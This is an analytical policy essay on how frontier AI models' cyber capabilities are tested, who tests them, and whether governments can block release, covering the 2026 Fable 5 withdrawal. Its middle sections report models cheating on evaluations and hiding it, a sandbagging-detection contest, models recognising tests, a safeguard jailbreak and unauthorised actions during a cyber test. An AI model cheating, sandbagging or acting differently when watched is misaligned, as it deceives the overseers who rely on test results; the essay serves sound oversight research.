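*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. The puzzles had little room left to measure further progress, so AISI relied more on its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps across several machines. Besides the 32-step Last Ones, AISI had a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack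 on an industrial control system.

Models were improving quickly on the ranges even before Mythos Preview. According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best run at any budget reached step 22. That is about two-thirds of the steps, but only about six of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. AISI later raised the estimate to 20 hours, so these human times are uncertain.

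In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but it couldn't finish Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that month, finished The Last Ones three times. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after its first tests, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

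With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real. If it is, a test of an early version can understate the capabilities of the version a company is about to sell, even when both have the same name.

#### Why old tests stop telling models apart

A test can distinguish two models only if at least one of them fails some of it. By May, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower hacking tasks every time, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth as well. AISI acknowledged that a cap this low understates what the models can do, but without it the scores would have been too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI kept the cap so that it could compare models over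 time. This is reasonable for measuring a trend but a poor basis for deciding whether one model is dangerous.

METR, the non-profit evaluator, had the same trouble with software tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's estimate of the length of task Opus 4.6 could complete ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest problems available. An official who needs to know whether a model can do a day's work or a week's could not tell from that range.

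The ranges are now becoming too easy as well. They contain an intentional route to the target and no defenders, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank. AISI planned to add active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, which should make the test harder and more realistic.

Another solution is to test against real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. The set is still useful because it shows a large difference between the two models and has enough unsolved challenges to measure stronger ones.

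OpenAI also wrote a new test for Astra from recently disclosed software flaws, because a model may have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A puzzle with one prepared answer could not have produced that evidence, but open-ended tests need experts who can recognise a new flaw.

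### Models that cheat, and models that may hold back

More attempts and more tokens improve a test only if the score reflects the skill the test is meant to measure. A model can inflate its score by cheating, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

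These figures cover attempts to cheat and are probably too low, because AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and it knows of no published score that was raised by cheating. It couldn't rely on the models to confess, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

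A model's cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded the runs with cheating. When it counted those runs as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

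Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would distort results in the opposite direction. Governments have more reason to fear it, because it would make a dangerous model look safe. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a 2025 contest between two of the institute's teams. The red team trained some models to hide their full ability by doing badly on certain tests, and trained others as harmless decoys. The blue team then tried ten methods of telling the sandbagging models from the decoys.

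Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones closely. Asking the models to admit to sandbagging also failed. Probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked fairly well until the red team gave its models odd habits that set off false alarms.

The most effective method was to train the model briefly on correct answers from the test itself. A single example restored full performance in every case. Honest models also improved, though, so the blue team could recover a hidden ability but could not tell whether anyone had hidden it. That is good enough for a capability test, where the tester mainly wants to know what the model can do. But testers need permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack, and the method may not work for open-ended tasks that have no perfect answer to train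 on.

The contest shows that the methods can fail, but not that real models sandbag, because the red team had trained AISI's models to underperform. A model that began sandbagging without such training might reveal it in its reasoning. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that a search of the institute's past test runs found no evidence of sandbagging, but did find some cases in which models recognised that they were being tested.

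Models can now recognise tests more easily. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent it had placed in an isolated environment identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may hold back, so a low score is less trustworthy than a high one. A larger token budget won't solve this problem, because a model can hold back for 100 million tokens as easily as for one million.

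### Which attacker the tests should match

Some evaluators think testers should push a model as hard as the best-resourced attacker would. AISI has followed this principle in hacking tests, giving agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it, and switching off the developers' filters to bring out the models' underlying abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether their testing matches the efforts of likely attackers. It gave one policy half marks because the developer listed sensible methods, such as fine-tuning and tools, without connecting them to what any attacker would do.

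The argument for this approach is that a low score from a weak test gives false comfort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't say how the testers drew the capability out. Computing also gets cheaper, so a run that only a state can afford this year may be within a criminal's budget in two years, and published weights will still be available then.

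The opposing view is that testing at this level is slow and expensive, and may exaggerate the danger from ordinary users. AISI's average cost in March was about $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in its full set would cost roughly $4,800. Making 149 attempts at each, to rule out a 2 per cent success rate, would cost about $143,000. A government can afford that for a major model, but reading the more than 14,000 transcripts would be harder. At ten minutes each, checking them for cheating would take one person over a year, and the developer may want to launch in a month. Automated monitors would shorten the work but miss some cases.

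The worry about exaggeration is also partly justified. A model that breaks into an undefended network once in 100 expensive attempts, with its safeguards off, may add little to what most criminals can already do. Treating it like a model that succeeds every time could delay a useful product and lead to filters that block customers' legitimate work.

Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This makes the disagreement easier to settle. At $85 per attempt, a success rate of 2 per cent means each successful attack costs $4,250, which a gang hoping for a large ransom would willingly pay. At 0.01 per cent the cost would be $850,000, which few attackers except states would spend. The measure leaves out the chance of getting caught, but officials can use it to judge who could plausibly use an ability that appears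 only under heavy testing.

Testers don't have to choose a single level of effort, because they can publish results across the full range of budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while results at small budgets show what everyone else could. An official deciding on a closed model can give more weight to the low-budget results, because the developer can tighten access later. For open weights, the high-budget results should count for more, because no one can withdraw the model when those attacks become cheaper.

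Testers also have to decide when to stop. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the amount of computing beyond which adding more doesn't help the model complete harder tasks. It has also released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise. Both should save money without hiding the model's best performance. But performance can level off because the testers' software is poor, so a plateau alone doesn't prove that they have found the model's limit.

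### What the three governments' rules imply

The EU's rule is the most demanding on paper, because its Code of Practice requires developers to at least match the attackers in their own risk scenarios. At current prices, matching even a weak attacker takes a lot of testing. The novice with $30,000 could pay for about 350 runs against The Last Ones at $85 each, and the criminal group with $1 million could pay for more than 11,000. A developer that stopped after five failures would struggle to claim it had matched either. It could make fewer runs than the attacker could afford if it had evidence, such as a curve that had clearly flattened, that further runs would reveal little. The Commission can also demand the access it would need to train a model against sandbagging.

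The UK has no rule on how hard testers must push, so AISI sets the standard through the tests it chooses to run on the models it receives. In practice the standard is high, because AISI tests at several budgets, publishes the caps it used and reports if a model was still improving when testing stopped. Its weak point is access, since it needs the developer's agreement to retrain a suspicious model or keep testing for another month.

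In the US, CAISI switches off safeguards to measure a model's maximum capability, and in its draft on benchmarks, NIST asks testers to report their settings, but neither sets a minimum testing budget. California lets developers choose their own. Whether a model crosses the classified hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409 also depends on the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If the threshold were 20 per cent, that model would exceed it only with the larger budget. A developer whose model scored below the threshold would need to know the budget to judge whether the result was reassuring.

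## Who should run the tests, and whether the thresholds may be secret

A test's result depends on the testers' skill, access and time, which depend largely on who the testers are. The table compares the four main kinds of organisation that attack frontier models for developers or governments.

| | Developer | Paid outside firm | Government institute, such as AISI or CAISI | Security agency, such as the NSA |
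|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model and its safeguards best | Often deep in one subject, such as hacking | Broad, with experience of several developers' models | Classified knowledge of real attacks and targets |
| Access | Everything, at any time | Whatever its contract provides, often for days | Whatever the developer agrees to | Up to 30 days under the US order, at an unpublished depth |
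| Independence | Profits from the release | Wants the next contract | Has nothing to sell, but needs developers' goodwill and ministers' support | Has nothing to sell, but in the US it judges by its own standard |
| What it can publish | Whatever it likes, beyond what the law requires | Usually what its contract allows | A lot in the UK, recently less in the US | Very little |

The developer runs most of the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran the majority of the evaluations itself. A developer can also monitor how its own staff use a model, which gives it evidence that outsiders rarely have. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. Outsiders who make a few hundred attempts would usually miss behaviour that rare.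 But the developer also decides how serious each finding is, and a serious finding can prevent a launch.

A paid testing firm has a weaker version of the same conflict of interest. If it has five clients of equal size, offending one could cost it a fifth of its revenue. It also has a reputation to protect, because few developers would pay for its approval if it passed a model that went badly wrong. Non-profits such as METR are under less commercial pressure, but developers can still refuse them access.

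Government institutes have no sales to lose, but politicians can stop them from publishing. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports.

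CAISI has still published some assessments since then, and NIST lists them, including those of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The public learns about CAISI's recent tests of American models largely from the companies that make them. Anthropic, for instance, reported that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards strong. That may well be true, but a developer has little reason to report a less flattering opinion.

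A security agency can keep its test questions secret for years, but it may be unable to explain its verdict, which leaves the developer with little idea what to fix. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, although most of the American system is voluntary.

### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Some reviewers have no access to the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a Norwegian research centre's review of how transparent and verifiable developers' safety reports are. Such a review can show that a figure is missing, but not that a reported figure is wrong. Testers who do have access to the model can get quite different kinds of access, and each kind supports a different conclusion.

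| What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether a customer can get harmful help from the product | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| The model without safeguards | Roughly how much harm a successful jailbreak would make possible | Whether a failure comes from lack of skill, poor prompts or deliberate underperformance |
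| The model's written reasoning | Whether it misunderstood the task, refused it or recognised a test | Anything it does not write down |
| The safeguards' design and scores | Where the defences are weakest, and why an attack got through | How long an attacker without this information would need |
| The weights, or equivalent control | Whether more training brings out hidden skills, and what happens inside the model | How well account monitoring would work against real criminals |

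*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups external testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs, which can include its written reasoning. They may also get a version without safeguards. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it on the testers' own data. White-box access gives full control over the model's internal state and how it is trained.

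Grey-box access can let testers measure how often a model would give a harmful answer in far fewer runs than black-box access. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and a black-box tester sees only the token it picks. Suppose a harmful command consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.35 in turn. It will write the whole command about 2 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.021). A black-box tester would have to sample the model about 140 times to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the command at least once, but a tester who can see the probabilities can calculate the rate after a single pass. This works only if the tester already knows what the harmful answer looks like, so it helps much more with a short command than with a long break-in that could succeed in many ways.

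Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model conceals, as it did in AISI's sandbagging contest. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity for things it never writes down. Anthropic did this to check whether Claude Mythos 5.2 treated its behaviour tests as tests and let that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence of this in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An outside tester with white-box access could try suppressing the awareness and running the same tests again. Outsiders without that access can't check the 43 per cent figure and have to guess what it means.

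Giving testers more access also increases the risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, that a dishonest tester could use a model without safeguards for a real attack, and that a testing firm working for several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving testers tools to examine them there, or by having the testers work on site.

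As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They think grey-box access is "clearly within reach", and developers have already provided parts of it. Grey-box access for at least one outside team looks like a reasonable minimum for the developer of the network-intrusion model. The model has a dangerous skill, and the case for releasing it depends on how much of that skill the tests have brought out.

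### How long outsiders get, and what they find

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. AISI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, a team can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it usually can't design a new test, build software suited to the model or repeat a run that failed because of a bug.

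Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days for a capability evaluation. Some tests of safeguards have lasted much longer, including AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which took about three months. Safeguard tests can run longer because a developer can share a prototype filter long before launch, whereas the finished model may exist for only a few weeks before customers get it. If outsiders start evaluating the model earlier, they may test a version that differs substantially from the one released.

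Even with these limits, outside testers have found problems that developers missed. The broadest evidence is the dozens of vulnerabilities AISI has reported, and two cases from 2026 show what a new tester can add.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Researchers at Amazon then found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but argued that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work. The outside researchers had clearly found a gap, but it is harder to judge whether the gap was dangerous, because the public assessment came from the company whose product had failed.

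The other case concerns behaviour. AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, and 17 of the 19 actions involved Claude Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But the finding and similar incidents that summer contributed to Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" by September. Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models acted in cyber evaluations.

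Outside testers often agree with the developer. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's own engineers at AI research, and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this. In September, METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 led to the same conclusion. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar agreement from outside testing.

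This agreement is stronger evidence if the teams used independent methods. If each of two teams has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they use the same benchmark, prompts and time limit, both may miss it almost 30 per cent of the time. The outside check would then add very little, even though the report would list two organisations.

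### The case for secret thresholds, and what it leaves out

The NSA's classified threshold for covered frontier models has supporters outside government. Experts at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the classified benchmarks as one of several steps towards managing security risks more systematically.

The main argument for secrecy is that a precise threshold can reveal what the government knows. If the test requires a model to exploit a weakness in the equipment that runs power stations, publishing the test would reveal that weakness to foreign hackers. Even the score alone could help them infer how strong an attack American officials think their defences can handle. Criminals could also use an official list of covered models to decide which accounts to steal. And a developer that knew the exact threshold could submit a version that scored just below it.

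These are good reasons to protect the test questions but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. AISI already publishes how often named models complete its simulated attacks, so criminals can compare those models without a list from the NSA. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that US export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

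The same split would work for AI. The NSA could announce a rule covering any model that breaks into a typical company network without help in at least one of every five attempts, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. The rule would reveal little that AISI hasn't already published, and it would include the testing budget, which people need to interpret the success rate. The developer of the network-intrusion model could run its own tests and reasonably estimate whether the rule applied. The agency could still choose the test networks in secret and change them at any time.

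A secret threshold also makes mistakes and favouritism hard to detect. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, objected in October 2026 that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts able to catch errors. If the agency lowered its threshold after seeing the score of a company the White House disliked, nobody outside the government would know. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the agency can't prove that it hasn't while the threshold is secret.

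The NSA could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of its classified standard before testing a model. The hash, a short string of characters computed from the document, would reveal nothing about the standard but would change if anyone edited it. In a dispute, an inspector with clearance could check that the agency had applied the standard it started with. De Mooy also proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, none of which would help an attacker.

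Secrecy can cause problems abroad too. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as uncertain whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a secret American document would determine whether AISI can check the results.

### Research centres as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess models. Universities or non-profits run these centres mainly for a government sponsor. The candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final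 decision.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud computing services. An independent assessor examines the service, and officials then decide whether to authorise it. But FedRAMP's assessors are usually hired by the company they assess. The proposed centres wouldn't depend on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

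The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. A rough calculation supports that view. Suppose a centre puts ten specialists on each model for six weeks, and each specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads. One assessment would cost about $460,000, and 12 a year would cost about $5.5 million. The yearly total is trivial for the Defense Department but more than half of CAISI's annual budget.

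Delay is a bigger problem. If the centre tested for 20 of the 30 days that the order allows and then handed over to the NSA, the NSA would have only ten days to examine the evidence and run its own tests. It would be better for the two to test at the same time. The developer would have to support both teams at once, but the testing would stay on schedule, and neither team could adjust its work to match the other's result.

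The proposal is weakest on conflicts of interest. The assessor would be independent of developers but not of the government body it is supposed to check, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also appoint and pay the centres. A laboratory that relies on the department for most of its work may hesitate to report that the NSA's benchmark is badly designed. The Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed and trust.

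A different sponsor would help. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends a similar centre for the Commerce Department. A centre there would be further from the NSA, though the White House's treatment of CAISI shows that the Commerce Department doesn't protect its testers from politics. Long contracts and a right to report to Congress would protect them better than a change of department alone.

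What the assessor is asked to do matters as much as who sponsors it. An assessor that only reruns the NSA's benchmark can catch a broken tool or a miscounted score, but it will repeat any mistake in the choice of tasks. To find those mistakes, it would need freedom to write its own tests and to say in its report if the official ones measure the wrong thing.

### Testing the testers

A blind replication could show how much a second assessor adds. The NSA and a research centre would receive the same version of a model and answer the same question, such as whether it can break into a typical company network at least one time in five. They would have equal time and computing budgets but write their own tests. Each would submit its answer to a third party before seeing the other's.

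The experiment would need models on both sides of the threshold, including several close to it, since any competent team can classify an extreme case. It would also need many models because, as with repeated attempts at a hacking task, ten agreements out of ten would be weak evidence. The two bodies would have to agree on 59 models in a row to show that they disagree less than 5 per cent of the time. Developers don't release that many frontier models in a year, but the experiment could also use older models and versions saved during training.

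Agreement wouldn't prove that either body was right, so the organisers should hide abilities in some of the models, as in AISI's sandbagging contest. They could then count what each team missed. They could also give some teams black-box access and others the weights, and some teams one week and others four. The results would show how many more hidden abilities testers find with more time or access, which developers and governments now mostly have to guess.

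If the research centre regularly disagreed with the NSA, or found hidden abilities the agency had missed, the case for a permanent outside assessor would be very strong. If they almost always agreed and missed the same few things, the money would be better spent on longer tests and deeper access for existing teams.

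## Whether testing should be compulsory and a failure should stop release

Better testers achieve little if nobody has to act on what they find. In June 2026, after outside researchers got past the safeguards on an Anthropic model, a US government order led the company to withdraw the model worldwide. This is the clearest case so far of a successful attack leading to a frontier model's withdrawal.

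### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Within three days, the government had learned that the Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

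| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm, and the company switched off both models for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sued the government |
| 26 June | The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
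| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new filter |

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including those living in the US and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and the shutdown lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

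The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

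Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer abroad sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests the law did not already cover it.

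The department's best reply would be that access can leak the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this reply but still finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answers as a release of its technology. Under the same rules, showing a foreigner in the US a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out its source code. The customer's lawsuit challenging the department's order made a similar objection, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

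*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside the testers. These commitments are useful for red teaming, but the government obtained them while Anthropic's best products were offline, so it would be odd to call them purely voluntary.

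### What standard the government applied

The order did not name any test that Fable 5 had failed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter.

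Public accounts of the jailbreak differ. Mayer Brown cites reports that it gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking skills, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company understood that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

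Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one example Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If the comparison is fair, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. The marginal risk test in NIST's draft guidance measures that added capability, and on that test the government overreacted.

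But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers produced. Another month of work on the same technique might have got more out of Fable 5 than a weaker model could give. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Their support is reassuring about the technical argument, although many defenders also wanted the product back.

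The jailbreak can't fully explain the order, because the department restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Mythos 5 already lacked some of the safeguards that the researchers had bypassed, and only vetted partners could use it, so a hole in Fable 5's filter did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. The department may have been worried about foreigners using the underlying model at all. That would be a standard based on the model's capabilities, and it would have applied on launch day.

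Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of the original safeguards, which makes the standard even harder to work out. CAISI's researchers may have formed that view after 12 June. If they held it earlier, the department either overruled its own experts or didn't ask them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, GovCon Wire reported. Approval is what a licensing system gives, and ten days before the letter, Executive Order 14409 had ruled out creating one.

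#### Why "no jailbreaks" would be a bad rule

Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The argument is self-interested but probably correct, because AISI regularly finds universal jailbreaks, which are much worse than narrow ones.

Such a rule would also reward weak testing. Suppose a red team finds a jailbreak in one developer's safeguards once in 1,000 hours on average, and the developer pays for 1,000 hours of attack. The developer has a 63 per cent chance (1 − e⁻¹) that the team finds at least one jailbreak and it fails the test. A competitor whose safeguards are ten times weaker, but which pays for only ten hours, has about a 10 per cent chance of failing (1 − e⁻⁰·¹).

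Cautious filters create a similar problem. Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past it would still not reach anything dangerous. The company calls this a safety margin and says the Amazon jailbreak fell within it. A developer with no margin would have allowed the same request, so there would have been no jailbreak to report.

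Officials therefore need to judge how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, but in June there was no agreed way to do this. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that uses four criteria. The table applies these criteria to the Amazon jailbreak as Anthropic described it. The ratings in the last column are illustrative.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if | The Amazon jailbreak |
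|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack | Probably low |
| Ease of use in an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try | Possibly high |
| Ease of discovery | It takes specialist knowledge | It is widely available online | Rising once the press had described it |

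The scale would have given the company and the department something specific to argue about, but it wouldn't have settled the matter, because the result depends on how an official combines the scores. This jailbreak would be moderately serious if the official averaged them, but trivial if the other scores counted only when capability gain was high. The second method is better for deciding whether to stop a release, since a jailbreak that is easy to use and easy to find does little damage if it gives users no new capability.

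### Three powers that are easy to confuse

People who call for "mandatory testing" can mean that a developer must test its own model, that it must let the government test it, or that the government can block the release. A country can adopt any of these without the others. The table shows where each jurisdiction stood in early December 2026.

| | Must the developer test? | Must it let the government test? | Can the government block release? |
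|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate it | Yes, through the AI Office's powers |
| UK | No | No, AISI relies on agreements | No power designed for this |
| US federal government | No | No, though refusing may have a price | No licensing power, but export controls had that effect on Fable 5 |
| California and New York | In effect, by methods it chooses and describes | No | No, they can only impose penalties |

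The American entry under government testing became less clear-cut after Fable 5. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution, according to S&P Global. Because Kessler can take a developer's product offline, his answer gives developers a strong reason to accept a test, but they still don't know which result would lead him to do so.

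The written law has so far been a poor guide to which government will stop a developer. The EU has all three powers in law but had not used the last one against any frontier model by early December. The US federal government has none of them by statute, yet it is the only one of the three governments whose order has taken such a model out of use.

### The case for compulsion

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest British case in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. It argues that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society accepts. Developers now largely make these decisions, although others, such as hospitals and banks, would bear most of the harm from a bad one.

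The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, and several correspond to the powers in the table. Developers have no duty to produce evidence of safety before release, and nobody independently verifies their claims. AISI has no statutory right to access models, and ministers have no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee lists models whose release is irreversible, such as those with open weights, as a separate gap.

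Filling only one of these gaps might do little to improve the system. If AISI had a right of access but no power to stop a release, it could only document a serious weakness before the launch. Ministers who could stop a release but had no test evidence would have to rely on rumours or a competitor's report. The committee puts the lack of agreed definitions of acceptable harm first, and the Fable 5 case supports that order. The US had found a way to stop the model, but Anthropic couldn't tell what to fix until after days of talks with officials.

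The committee doesn't think a testing law would be enough. It says five approaches may be needed together: targeted regulation, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty matters for red teaming because it wouldn't prescribe a method. A developer would have to run whatever tests a careful company would run against current attackers, and following an outdated checklist would be no defence. The drawback is uncertainty, since a company might learn only in court that its testing had fallen short.

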